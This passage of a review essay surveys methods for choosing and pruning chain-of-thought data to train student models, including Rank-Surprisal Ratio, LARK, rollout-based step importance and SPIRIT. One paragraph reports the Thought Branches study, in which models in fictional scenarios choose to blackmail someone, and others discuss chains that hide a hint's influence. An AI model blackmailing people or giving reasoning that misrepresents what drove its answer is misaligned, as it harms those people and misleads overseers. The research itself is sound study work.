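GRACE, the score that Panigrahi and colleagues developed for choosing a teacher, uses the gradients that the chains produce in the student. Rule-based quality is a much cruder score that combines the length of a chain with how often it contains "check", "verify", "perhaps", "might", "therefore" and "since". Counting these words predicted the students' results better than a 32-billion-parameter judge that graded factual accuracy, logical rigour, completeness, efficiency and presentation.

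The ratio's lead is large, but each correlation is based on only 11 teachers. With 11 points, the 95% confidence interval is very roughly 0.5 to 0.96 for a correlation of 0.86, and about 0.1 to 0.9 for one of 0.65. Testing five students adds less evidence than it seems to, because they all learned from the same chains. The ratio does hold up in one harder test. When the three alien teachers are left out, its correlation for Qwen-2.5-7B stays above 0.8, while the correlation for plain surprisal disappears.

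The choice of cap also matters. Raising it from 100 to 500 reduced the average correlation only slightly, to 0.82, but lowering it to 50 reduced the correlation to 0.70, as much as removing the cap did. A developer with a different student or another kind of text would have little basis for choosing the value in advance.

### Choosing one chain out of 33

A score that ranks teachers may still be poor at choosing between chains, so Yang and colleagues tested this separately. Each problem had 33 candidate chains, three from each teacher, and each selection rule chose one. The table gives the students' mean accuracy on the four mathematics tests. The last row comes from the earlier training runs and gives the accuracy from training on a single good teacher's chains.

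| Chains used for training | Qwen-3-14B | Qwen-3-4B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Qwen-2.5-3B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 70.2% | 53.9% | 45.7% | 27.9% | 22.1% |
| Lowest surprisal | 73.4% | 53.3% | 46.4% | 28.9% | 23.5% |
| Highest rule-based quality | 72.3% | 58.0% | 51.6% | 31.2% | 25.8% |
| Highest judge score | 73.4% | 59.1% | 51.8% | 32.8% | 25.6% |
| Lowest Rank-Surprisal Ratio | 78.6% | 61.4% | 53.2% | 34.8% | 28.5% |
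| All from QwQ-32B | 77.4% | 61.2% | 52.0% | 33.0% | 27.1% |

The ratio beat every other selection rule for every student, and it beat random choice by about seven points on average. It beat training on QwQ-32B's chains alone by only about one point. QwQ-32B wrote 45% to 77% of the chains the ratio selected, so most of the benefit came from finding a good teacher, and a smaller part from picking the right chain for each problem.

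In a second test, with seven teachers and without QwQ-32B, selection by the ratio again beat random choice and the judge, giving Qwen-3-14B 76.8% and Qwen-2.5-7B 50.0%. But each student had done slightly better when trained only on the chains of its best teacher among those seven, with 77.2% and 52.0%. A developer with enough compute for a few trial runs might therefore learn as much by training on each teacher's chains separately. Using the ratio takes less compute. It ranked the teachers equally well from 200 chains each, and scoring 5,000 chains took about one GPU-hour, compared with 12 for the judge.

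The selected chains were no more accurate than the rest. For Qwen-2.5-7B, 81% of them had correct answers, about the same as in the whole pool. Removing chains with wrong answers before applying the ratio lowered the average result slightly, from 51.3% to 50.7%. This fits the earlier evidence that wrong chains do limited harm in multi-step mathematics.

Training on selected chains is also not always better than training on more data. Yang and colleagues trained each student on 55,000 chains, one from each teacher for every problem. Qwen-3-14B scored lower than it did with the 5,000 selected chains (72.7% against 78.6%), but LLaMA-3.1-8B scored much higher (41.5% against 28.5%). They suggest that the LLaMA model had previously been trained on less reasoning and needed more examples.

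All the training problems were mathematical. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, students trained on chains selected by the ratio averaged 40.4%, compared with 36.6% for chains selected by the judge and 35.3% for random chains. This shows some transfer from mathematics to science, but not that the ratio can select good chains about science, law or code.

### The conflict over influence scores

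Influence scores did worst in the comparison of teachers, although Humane and colleagues had reported in 2025 that filtering mathematical reasoning data by influence worked better than filtering by perplexity. An influence score estimates how the loss on a set of evaluation problems would change if one training chain counted slightly more. In its usual form it is

$$I = g_{\text{eval}}^{\top} H^{-1} g_{\text{chain}}$$

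where $g_{\text{eval}}$ and $g_{\text{chain}}$ are the gradients of the loss on the evaluation problems and on the chain, and $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss. A high score means that learning from the chain should also reduce the evaluation loss.

The figure of 0.11 understates how strongly influence correlated with student results. Yang and colleagues averaged the signed correlations, so positive and negative values partly cancelled, and then took the absolute value of the average. For individual students, the absolute correlation ranged from 0.19 to 0.59. Higher influence went with better results for three students and with worse results for LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-3B. A developer could not use such a score without first finding out whether higher values go with better or worse results for the student being trained.

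The two findings can both be true, because Humane and colleagues used influence to choose examples, whereas the correlation of 0.11 comes from ranking whole teachers. Yang and colleagues did not include influence in their selection test. They also had to approximate heavily, because computing a large model's exact curvature is impractical, and the scores still took 32 GPU-hours for 5,000 chains. Their result is a good reason not to choose a teacher by influence, but it doesn't settle whether influence is useful for choosing chains from one teacher.

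### LARK and a different verdict on the same chains

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LARK*, start from how fast the student's loss would fall during training. Computing this exactly takes a gradient for every chain, so they estimate it from the student's probabilities. For each token, they take the squared error between the student's predicted distribution and the teacher's actual token:

$$e_t = (1-p_t)^2 + \sum_{v \neq y_t} \pi_t(v)^2$$

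Here $p_t$ is the probability of the teacher's token $y_t$, and $\pi_t(v)$ is the probability of any other token $v$. If $b_k$ is the average squared error of chain $k$ and $\ell_k$ its average surprisal, their score simplifies to

$$g_k \propto 2b_k - \frac{\sum_i b_i}{\sum_i \ell_i}\,\ell_k$$

with the sums running over all candidates for the same question. Higher is better.

The squared error cannot exceed 2, while surprisal has no upper limit. A chain's score therefore rises when the student gets tokens wrong, but falls when it assigns them extremely low probability. The score is also higher when the student is confident in a wrong token. Suppose the student gives "24" a probability of 0.02, so the surprisal is 3.91 however the remaining probability is distributed. The squared error is about 1.77 if the student gives 0.9 to a single wrong date, but about 0.97 if it spreads the remainder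 thinly over about a hundred tokens.

A developer can also keep several chains per question and weight them by how far each one exceeds the best rejected chain. For one vector problem, the top three chains got weights of 48%, 39% and 14%.

Yu and colleagues used the same pool of 33 chains per problem as Yang and colleagues. The table shows results averaged over three mathematics tests and GPQA-Diamond when each rule selected one chain per problem. A question counts as solved if any of five attempts is right.

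| How the chain was chosen | Qwen-2.5-7B | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 48.4% | 32.8% | 21.0% |
| Lowest perplexity | 46.4% | 31.6% | 13.2% |
| Highest judge score | 48.7% | 30.1% | 22.7% |
| Highest local naturalness | 49.5% | 33.5% | 22.8% |
| Lowest Rank-Surprisal Ratio | 50.9% | 32.4% | 22.5% |
| LARK | 58.0% | 41.1% | 26.3% |

LARK performed clearly best, and the ratio was barely better than random choice. The two studies' results also conflict on the teachers. In this study, chains from the GPT-OSS models and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus were among the best for Qwen-2.5-7B on AMC, a set of competition problems, but in the study by Yang and colleagues, the same chains were the worst for the same student.

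Differences in training and testing might explain this. Yu and colleagues trained for half as many passes over the data as Yang and colleagues, at half the learning rate. Their Qwen-2.5-7B student, trained on the ratio's selections, solved 67.3% of MATH-500 problems in five attempts, whereas Yang and colleagues' version averaged 86.6% per attempt. Chains from GPT-OSS and Phi-4 are a quarter to a third as long as most of the others, and perhaps a student with less training learns better from short chains.

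Counting a question as correct if any of five answers is right also rewards variety. On GPQA-Diamond, where each question has four options, five random guesses would include the right one 76% of the time, while LARK's best student scored 66.0%. LARK also led on AMC (65.9% against 59.4% for the ratio) and MATH-500 (70.2% against 67.3%), so its advantage does not come only from GPQA.

Yu and colleagues trained each student once per rule, and their error bars cover only the randomness of the answers. They also describe every chain in the pool as correct, although Yang and colleagues found that only 78% to 86% of each teacher's chains reached the right answer. The safest reading of the two studies is that a chain suits a student under a particular training recipe. Before relying on either score, a developer should compare it with random selection, using the recipe planned for the final model.

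### Adding the answer or a quality score

The scores so far take no account of whether a chain supports the right answer. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient CoT Distillation*, measure this with what they call rationale difficulty. It compares the perplexity of the known answer $a$ when the student has read the question $q$ and the chain $r$ with its perplexity when the student has read only the question:

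$$RD = \frac{\text{PPL}(a \mid r, q)}{\text{PPL}(a \mid q)}$$

Despite the name, a low value means the chain makes the answer easy to predict. If chain D raises the probability of "no" from 0.5 to 0.9, its value is 0.5/0.9, or 0.56. If chain C lowers it to 0.1, its value is 5, so the filter would drop C. But it could well keep B, which also leads to "no". The filter is vulnerable to answer leakage too, because a chain that simply asserts the known answer could get the lowest value.

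Yan and colleagues' full method, MoRSD, raises the share of chains with correct answers to a set level, removes near-duplicates, and then keeps the three chains per question with the lowest rationale difficulty. They report an average gain of 4.6% over their baseline with fewer chains. For the smallest student, leaving out the last step lowered mean accuracy over seven tests from 39.9% to 36.0%, and leaving out either of the other steps lowered it by about as much. All the students were Flan-T5 models, which are old and weak by current standards. Even with the full method, the smallest solved only 14 of 152 one-equation problems. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their difficulty score may not reflect logical soundness.

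Data-Model Compatibility, a score that Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) propose in *Tailoring the Curriculum*, adds a general quality score to the student's view. A reward model rates the quality $Q$ of each chain. Difficulty $D$ is the logarithm of the chain's perplexity given the question divided by its perplexity without it. The student's capability $C$, scaled from 0 to 1, comes from a "placement test" that measures how probable the student finds 100 high-quality chains. The score blends a formula for weak students, $M_L$, with one for strong students, $M_H$:

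$$\text{DMC} = (1-f)\,M_L(Q,D) + f\,M_H(Q,D), \qquad f = \frac{C^2}{C^2+(1-C)^2}$$

For a student with a capability of 0.8, 94% of the score comes from the formula for strong students. In that formula, raising difficulty by one unit lowers the score by only about 10%, so the score depends mostly on the reward model's rating.

Across eight student models and five sets of mathematics and common-sense questions, this score had an average correlation of 0.612 with accuracy after training, compared with 0.555 for the quality rating alone. The comparison somewhat favours the new score, because Huang and colleagues searched for the formula that maximised this correlation. They also built six of the 17 training sets for each task by sorting chains into high, medium and low quality, so differences in quality may be easier to detect than in ordinary data. They report that selecting chains by the score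 improved students, and that selecting again before each pass over the data, as the student changed, improved them further.

### Fit to the student and fit to the task

These scores are general criteria because they use the same formula for arithmetic and tenancy law. They depend on the student model, but less than their designers intended. QwQ-32B's chains had the best Rank-Surprisal Ratio for all five students. When Yang and colleagues computed every score with Qwen-3-14B instead of the student they were going to train, the average correlation fell only from 0.86 to 0.79. Much of what the ratio measures therefore seems to be a property of the teacher's writing that suits many models.

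The scores also differ in how much they depend on the task. The ratio, local naturalness and LARK need only the question, the chain and the student. Rationale difficulty also needs the answer. Influence depends on the task most, because it uses evaluation problems that represent what the developer wants the student to do. If those problems were all deposit disputes, a chain that taught the student to look for the return of the keys should score well without anyone having to write that rule down. But someone would have to collect the disputes and their solutions, and the evidence that influence scores work is mixed.

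For Dana's case, the ratio would avoid one mistake of the text scores, which ranked chain C too highly because it repeated the agreement. Copied words are predictable, so they raise the ratio and count against the chain. However, chain B's miscounted date might score as well as the correct one. A developer could first apply the task-specific check on the keys, which leaves A and D, and then use the ratio to choose between them for a given student. In mathematics, filtering for right answers before applying the ratio lowered scores by less than a point on average, so combining the two need not hurt performance much. None of these studies combined the ratio with a check on the reasoning itself.

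For cases where none of the teachers' chains suits the student, Yang and colleagues suggest using the ratio to guide rewriting. The rewritten chains would also need the task check, because replacing "24" with the more predictable "15" might improve a chain's fit to the student but make its reasoning wrong.

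## Measuring which steps decide the answer, and whether quality scores find them

Scores such as perplexity average over a whole chain, so the date that settles Dana's case counts no more than the words around it. To test whether a general criterion finds the steps that matter, researchers need a measure of importance that does not depend on how a step reads. Several groups have measured importance by editing a chain, or restarting it partway through, and recording what happens next. Their measures often identify different steps as important.

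### Deleting or corrupting a step

The simplest method is to remove a step and see what changes. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) removed single sentences from chains that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for 15 grade-school problems. They kept the other sentences and had the model regenerate a later one. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they counted the removed sentence as a cause of the original. This method can detect changes that don't affect the answer. In a problem about a runner's weekly distance, removing "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" led the model to start planning instead of noting the length of a sprint. The models solved all 15 problems, so the removal probably wouldn't have changed the total.

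Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, measured the effect on the answer instead. They replaced a step with an irrelevant fact in the same writing style, let the model continue from there, and compared the log-probability of the original answer $a$ before and after:

$$s_i = \ln \frac{P(a \mid q, c)}{P(a \mid q, c'_i)}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $c$ is the original chain, and $c'_i$ is the chain with step $i$ replaced and the rest regenerated. A score of 2 means the replacement made the answer about 7.4 times less likely.

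They also report a version that leaves later steps unchanged. That version can miss a step whose content appears again later. If someone deleted chain A's sentence about Dana returning the keys on 10 March, the next sentence, "So the clock started on 10 March", would still supply the date.

A model can also recover deleted information from its own knowledge. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025), Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues therefore edited the model instead of the text. They adjusted its weights to erase the information contained in one reasoning step, checked that its other abilities were intact, and had it answer without writing any reasoning. If the answer changed, the model had probably relied on that information.

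Inserted text causes a different problem, because it may be unlike anything the model would write at that point. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied fictional scenarios in which a model can blackmail someone. They inserted sentences expressing, for example, doubt or ethical concern. Sentences that were handwritten or borrowed from other chains had almost no effect on how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences with the same intended meaning had much larger effects when the model itself produced them at that point. Macar and colleagues also found that models often bring a removed idea back later in the chain, so a single deletion can understate how much depends on it.

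### Restarting the chain

Resampling avoids artificial text. A rollout is a fresh completion sampled from a given point in a chain. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, sampled 100 rollouts from just before each sentence and 100 from just after it. From the first group, they kept only rollouts in which the model wrote something with a different meaning in place of the original sentence. They then compared the final answers:

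$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\left[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\right]$$

$A$ is the answer when the model continues from the original sentence $S_i$, and $A'$ is the answer when it writes a different sentence, $T_i$, instead. The KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how much the distributions of $A$ and $A'$ differ.

Bogdan and colleagues used ten problems that a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one chain with a right answer and one with a wrong answer. The chains averaged 144 sentences. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work influenced the answer more than calculations or recalled facts did. But when the researchers interrupted the model after each sentence and forced it to answer immediately, calculations had the largest effect.

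One of their problems, which helps explain the difference, is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Five digits of four bits each suggest 20, but the leading 6 needs only three bits, so the answer is 19. Suppose a chain heading for 20 includes a sentence proposing to convert the number to decimal as a check. A model forced to answer right after that sentence is no more likely to be correct, because it has not calculated anything yet, but a model that can continue may well find the error. The arithmetic that follows produces the right number, but the model was likely to do it once it had adopted the plan.

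### Advantage and its sampling error

Du and colleagues use a measure from reinforcement learning. Let $V(s)$ be the probability that a rollout from the partial chain $s$ reaches a given answer. The advantage of a step $a$ is the change in that probability once the model has written the step:

$$A(s,a) = V(s \circ a) - V(s)$$

where $s \circ a$ is the partial chain with the step added. The "given answer" can be the correct one or the one that the chain originally reached. Du and colleagues mostly use the original answer, though for chains that end correctly the two are the same. Unlike KL divergence, advantage shows whether a step moved the model towards the answer or away from it, and it ignores shifts among other answers.

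Suppose that a developer wants to measure the step "So the clock started on 10 March" in chain A. Of 50 rollouts from just before it, 30 end in "no". Of 50 from just after it, 36 do. The estimated advantage is 0.72 − 0.60, or 0.12, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{50} + \frac{0.72 \times 0.28}{50}} \approx 0.094$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.30, so the step may have helped a lot or done nothing. Du and colleagues calculate that one such comparison can reliably detect only jumps of about 28 percentage points or more when the starting probability is near one half. Detecting a jump of 10 points would take about 392 rollouts at each position.

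Even 50 rollouts per step would be too many for most filters. A 100-step chain would need about 5,000 completions, and 1,000 such chains would need about five million. A text score that found the same steps with little compute would therefore be very useful.

### A necessary step with no advantage

Du and colleagues give the example of a model that evaluates a logical expression, such as "not (true and false)". A step-by-step solution has to establish that "true and false" is false. If the model always does this correctly, all 50 rollouts started before the step and all 50 started after it reach the right answer. The step's advantage is therefore zero, even though the solution needs it.

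A formula that Du and colleagues derive shows how far the two ideas can diverge. If $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the model writes step $a$ next, the difference between writing that step and writing anything else is

$$A_{\text{LOO}}(s,a) = \frac{A(s,a)}{1-\pi(a \mid s)}$$

Suppose the model writes the necessary step 98% of the time and then always succeeds, but always fails when it writes something else. The probability of success is 0.98 before the step and 1 after it, so the advantage is only 0.02. Dividing this advantage by the probability of writing something else, also 0.02, gives 1, which means that success depends entirely on the step. Du and colleagues did not test this second measure, because it is hard to decide when two differently worded steps count as the same.

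*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* similarly distinguishes how much a model's behaviour depends on its earlier steps from which earlier steps logically support a later one. A low advantage is a poor reason to discard a step from training data. If a teacher is already reliable on tenancy agreements, the inference in chain D may have almost no advantage because the teacher would have made it anyway, but a weaker student might not make it.

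### How rarely one step decides the answer

Du and colleagues took 30 problems from each of six mathematics benchmarks, ranging from grade-school exercises to the AIME competition. Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters each generated ten responses per problem with thinking mode off, giving 1,800 responses per model. The smallest model also answered three of the sets with thinking mode on. The researchers then sampled 50 rollouts at every step.

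To reduce the noise, they assumed that the probability of reaching the final answer stays level for a stretch of steps and then jumps. They used an algorithm to find these stretches and pooled the rollouts within each one. A stretch of 25 steps has 1,250 rollouts, enough to detect much smaller jumps. The method labels a step as consequential if there is at least a 95% probability that the jump exceeds 10 percentage points and the jump can be traced to that step alone.

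The labels were stable. When Du and colleagues chose steps using half of the rollouts, 97% to 99% of the choices replicated in the other half, compared with only 10% to 36% when steps were chosen by ordinary significance tests on one step at a time.

Without thinking mode, only 1.8% of steps in the smallest model's responses qualified on five of the benchmarks, and 2.3% on the sixth, AMC 23. With thinking mode on, about 0.5% qualified. The median jump was large, at about 31 points.

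A developer could not necessarily remove the other 98%, because the rule discards about a quarter of the sufficiently large jumps when it cannot trace them to a single step. It is also a poor fit for influence that builds up gradually. Macar and colleagues found this kind of influence in chains that a model had written after seeing a misleading hint. As they copied longer parts of these chains into prompts without the hint, the model became steadily more likely to give the hinted answer, and usually no single sentence was responsible.

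Some chains contain no consequential step because the model was already likely to succeed. With thinking mode off, the probability of a right answer was clearly above one half at every step in 25% of the smallest model's responses and 39% of the largest model's. Chains for easier benchmarks were less likely to contain a consequential step. A filter that required one would therefore remove many sound chains for questions that are easy for the teacher.

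The two similar self-checks in the earlier geometry solution show how hard these steps are to recognise. In the first, the model questions the problem setup in general, which changed nothing. In the second, it questions the coordinates of point A, which raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. With 50 rollouts on each side, a difference of 42 points has a standard error of about 8, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The second check is more specific, but it would have achieved little if point A had been in the right place. To judge its importance, a reader would have to redo the geometry and estimate whether the model would have found the mistake without it.

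### How well people and models find the important steps

Levy and colleagues gave 80 people with university degrees 50 multiple-choice questions about the chains described above. Each question asked which of four sentences would change a later sentence if it were removed. People chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even when at least half agreed on an answer, that answer was right only about 40% of the time. This task may have been harder than finding steps that affect the final answer, because a trivial change in direction counted as an effect. But Tutek and colleagues, who measured effects on final answers, also found that people did not consider the important steps plausible as explanations.

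Du and colleagues used their own labels to test four Qwen models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Each model read the question, the correct answer, the full response and one step, then estimated the step's advantage. The researchers also trained versions of the same four models, which they call critics, on probabilities measured from rollouts, using 80% of the data for five benchmarks. The tests used the remaining 20% and all of AMC 23.

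Only about 2% of the steps are consequential, so a judge that called every step unimportant would be right 98% of the time. Du and colleagues therefore used the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) instead of accuracy. They ranked the steps by predicted importance and measured precision and recall at each point in the ranking. Precision is the share of the steps selected so far that are consequential, and recall is the share of all consequential steps found so far. PR-AUC is roughly the average precision as recall rises from 0 to 1, and a random ranking scores about 0.02.

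Sampling noise in the labels keeps even a perfect ranking from scoring 1. To estimate the best realistic score, the researchers used half of the rollouts to predict labels derived from the other half, which gave a noise ceiling of about 0.6. The table shows results on the held-out 20%.

| Method | Chains | PR-AUC | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best prompted judge | All | 0.065 | About 0.6 |
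| Trained critics | Wrong final answer | 0.28–0.30 | About 0.6 |
| Trained critics | Right final answer | 0.065–0.10 | 0.51–0.64 |

The best judge reached about a ninth of the ceiling, and about a sixth of it on AMC 23. Training helped, but mostly on chains with wrong answers. Part of that improvement may come from the consequential step in these chains often being the one that states the final answer, which is easy to spot.

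Chains with right answers matter most for filtering because an answer check has usually removed the others. Suppose a developer has 10,000 steps from such chains, about 200 of them consequential, and selects the 50 that a critic ranks highest. At the precision Du and colleagues report, between 4 and 8 of the 50 would be consequential. If the developer instead selected the top 50 from a ranking based on a separate set of rollouts, about 36 would be.

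Better methods may narrow this gap. The critics were trained on at most 150 different problems. The prompted judges improved with size, so today's strongest models might do better than a 27-billion-parameter one. But the largest critic was hardly better than the smallest, which suggests that the text contains limited information about a step's advantage. The problem is also harder for the long chains that developers now commonly use as training data. With thinking mode on, the critics scored between 0.037 and 0.066 against a ceiling of about 0.3.

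### What the results mean for general scores

No published study appears to have compared ROSCOE-type scores with measured step importance. Golovneva and colleagues tested their scores on deliberately damaged reasoning chains and against experts' error labels. There is reason to expect a poor match with step importance, because ROSCOE's faithfulness score is higher for steps that resemble the problem, while Bogdan and colleagues found that recalled facts had little influence on the answer. A step that proposes converting a number to decimal may also change the answer without resembling anything in the problem.

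ReCEval's informativeness score might do better, since it measures how much a step raises the probability of the answer. But it works much like the forced-answer test, so it would probably rate calculations above plans. Du and colleagues have published their rollouts, so researchers could check both predictions by scoring the same steps.

Judge filters may still be useful despite the results for judges. CaSE, for instance, rates steps for relevance and coherence, and a step can have both without being decisive. *Learning What to Learn* (2026), a method for choosing training data for small models, comes closer to measuring importance. Its judge rates how much deleting a step would weaken the remaining chain's support for the correct answer, under instructions not to fill the gap with its own reasoning. The necessary step in the logical expression should score highly on this scale despite having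 no advantage. The rating therefore concerns logical support, which Du and colleagues did not test.

Confusing these two kinds of importance can weaken a benchmark. *C2-Faith* (2026) tests judges on 450 chains in which human annotators had marked every step as correct and helpful. It replaces or deletes some of these steps, and cites *Thought Anchors* as evidence that such steps have an outsized causal effect on the answer. But *Thought Anchors* did not study those annotations, and it found that ordinary calculations tended to have little influence. Detecting the changes shows that a judge can find a break in the argument, which is useful, but not that it can find the steps on which the model's answer depended.

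### Decorative steps

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, looked for steps that have almost no effect on the answer. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, forced the model to answer immediately, and measured the change in the probability of its original answer. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in all the earlier steps changed too. The second test gives credit to a self-check that is redundant when the earlier work is sound but could rescue the answer when it is not. The True-Thinking Score averages the size of the two effects:

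$$\text{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|\text{effect with intact context}| + |\text{effect with altered context}|\right)$$

Suppose changing the date in one of chain A's steps lowers the probability of "no" from 0.95 to 0.91 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.50 to 0.48 when they are altered. The step's score is the average of the two drops, (0.04 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.03.

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH, nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, as were about 35% from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% from Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks that the model appeared not to use. These figures are compatible with Du and colleagues' 2% because the thresholds are so different that a step with an effect of 0.03 counts as neither decorative nor consequential.

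The score probably misses some important steps. Forcing an immediate answer undervalues plans, as it did in *Thought Anchors*, and changing numbers reveals little about a step that contains none. A step can also score low because the model rightly ignores the corrupted version, as a competent solver should when every earlier step is right and the final check is corrupted.

Still, the score identifies steps that a model can do without. When Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps and gave Nemotron3-Super-120B the rest, the model kept most of its accuracy. Its accuracy fell quickly when they removed the highest-scoring steps instead. They also found that training a model on chains with the low-scoring steps removed shortened its reasoning without reducing its accuracy.

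### Keeping chains whose corruption changes the answer

A developer who wants causally faithful chains could keep only those that change the answer when corrupted. In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) used this filter to choose examples for analysis, not for training. They inserted flawed steps into Qwen3-4B's reasoning about whether requests were safe, then separated the cases where its performance fell from the rest. The inserted step had a lasting effect on the model's internal activity when performance fell, and a smaller effect that soon faded when it did not.

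Swaroop and colleagues used the idea for training. They kept examples with a score $s_i$ between 0.5 and 8, meaning that replacing the step made the original answer between about 1.6 and 3,000 times less likely. In examples that scored lower, the model had usually ignored or corrected the replacement, and in examples that scored higher, the text was usually incoherent.

The researchers trained the student to reproduce what the model had written after the irrelevant fact, not the fact itself or the original chains. For the higher-scoring examples, they also added the correct answer at the end and gave it a separate weight in the loss.

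Faithfulness, as Swaroop and colleagues measure it, rose for all three models on all three benchmarks. The comparison models were trained only on final answers. On grade-school mathematics, Qwen3-8B's faithfulness score rose from 0.58 to 1.33, and its accuracy was 87%, against 90% for the comparison model. Mistral-7B's score rose from 1.16 to 1.71, and its accuracy was 41%, against 50%. The paper reports no significant change in accuracy, but its error ranges for those two Mistral accuracies do not overlap. On StrategyQA, Mistral was more accurate than the comparison model, at 84% against 77%.

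Without the correct answers, Qwen3-8B's faithfulness score on grade-school mathematics rose to 3.14, but its accuracy dropped sharply to 39%. A higher score means a false or irrelevant statement more easily changes the model's answer. That shows greater reliance on the written reasoning, but it may also mean the model is worse at detecting and correcting mistakes.

This kind of filter can also reject good teaching material. One of the study's examples asks whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore, an energetic dance music, at a funeral. The untrained model gave four sensible steps, but all of them scored zero because nothing could change its answer. Chains A and D would also fail if the teacher was going to answer "no" whatever the steps said. Chain C could pass if its bad final step caused the teacher to answer "yes". Causal faithfulness and sound reasoning are separate qualities,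 so a developer who wants both has to check for both.

Corruption tests also cover only part of causal faithfulness. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) points out that the prompt should influence the answer through the chain. A chain can affect the answer and still leave out a hint that also affected it. Du and colleagues found that such a hint can make the reasoning matter much less. When Qwen3-1.7B judged 100 personal disputes, 58% of its responses contained a consequential step, but only 15% did after the researchers added a sentence giving an expert's supposed opinion. Showing a teacher model the correct answer before it writes its reasoning might produce similar chains, although the experiment did not test this.

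*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) argues that keeping only chains with right answers changes the average faithfulness of the sample. Faithfulness measured after the answer check therefore describes only the chains that passed, not the teacher's reasoning in general.

### Importance to the teacher and value to the student

All these measures describe the model that wrote the chain, or at least a model reading its own reasoning. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) notes that a student trained on the chain may not come to depend on the same steps. Its small test offers some evidence that students do. After a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on chains from a 7-billion-parameter teacher, the two models' attention was more closely concentrated on the same sentences. But similar attention does not show that those sentences taught the student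 anything.

The choice of model for the rollouts can therefore change which steps seem important. Math-Shepherd, the process reward model that selected worse training chains than random choice, learned from labels based on eight rollouts per step. Du and colleagues point out that a different model wrote the chains than produced these rollouts, and that probabilities estimated with one model may not hold for the other.

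A filter could benefit from running the rollouts with a different model if that model is the student. Suppose the teacher always starts the clock when Dana returns the keys, but the student reaches the right answer in 20 of 50 rollouts before reading the step that says to do so and in 43 of 50 afterwards. The step has no advantage for the teacher and an advantage of 0.46 for the student. The student's advantage would measure more directly what the student lacks, though not what it would retain after training. None of these studies trained a student on chains selected this way.

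## Removing or reweighting single steps

Running rollouts at every step takes too much compute for most training sets, so methods that act on single steps use scores that need far less. Developers can use these scores to drop low-scoring chains, cut weak steps, or keep the text and change how much each step counts in the training loss.

Cutting individual steps keeps the sound steps that would be lost by dropping the whole chain, but it can leave a gap in the reasoning. Without the sentence "Fourteen days later is 24 March", chain A goes straight from "So the clock started on 10 March" to "On 20 March the landlord still has time". A person can supply the missing date, but a student model trained on many such chains may learn to state the conclusion without working out the date, and then get harder cases wrong.

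Researchers disagree about how much gaps matter. *Mind the Gap* (2025) treats them as defects to repair. The researchers trained a model to find and write missing steps, using complete mathematical solutions from which they had deleted steps. They left about a fifth of the solutions whole so that the model also learned when nothing was missing. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) argues that removing a continuous stretch of steps can make training more effective, because a pretrained model can infer what is missing. Both could be right, since randomly deleting two-thirds of the steps left one student model worse than before training, whereas deleting only the steps that CaSE scored low helped another.

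### SPIRIT: deleting and merging by perplexity

Cui, He and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Perplexity-Guided Refinement for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, call their method SPIRIT. For fine-tuning data, it works as follows:

1. Compute the perplexity of the whole chain, given the question, under the model that will learn from it.
2. Remove each step in turn, and find the step whose removal gives the lowest perplexity.
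3. If that perplexity is more than $t_2$ times the original, stop.
4. If it is less than $t_1$ times the original, delete the step.
5. If it lies in between, have a capable language model fold the step into its neighbours. Keep the merged version if its perplexity is lower than after plain deletion, and otherwise delete the step.
6. Return to step 2 with the shortened chain.

Merging steps is meant to prevent gaps in the reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, one step calculates that 40 − 4 = 36 students are present, and the next calculates 36 × 3/4 = 27. Deleting the first step would leave the 36 unexplained, so the merged version is (40 − 4) × 3/4 = 27.

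The table shows the student's accuracy on a subset of MATH after training on chains pruned to different degrees. The numbers in brackets are the average number of tokens the student wrote.

| Steps removed | Light pruning | Heavier | Heaviest |
|---|---|---|---|
| By SPIRIT, with merging | 69.7% (143) | 69.0% (117) | 60.8% (81) |
| At random | 65.6% (145) | 55.1% (113) | 51.4% (98) |
| Those that SPIRIT would keep longest | 62.3% (141) | 53.9% (112) | 45.2% (92) |

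Before training, the model scored 64.2% and wrote about 367 tokens per answer. The table has no student trained on unpruned chains, so it doesn't show whether pruning lowered accuracy. But SPIRIT clearly chose better steps to remove than random pruning did. Its students scored 4 points higher with light pruning, 14 with heavier pruning and 9 with the heaviest. With the heaviest pruning, its student also wrote shorter answers than the one trained on randomly pruned chains.

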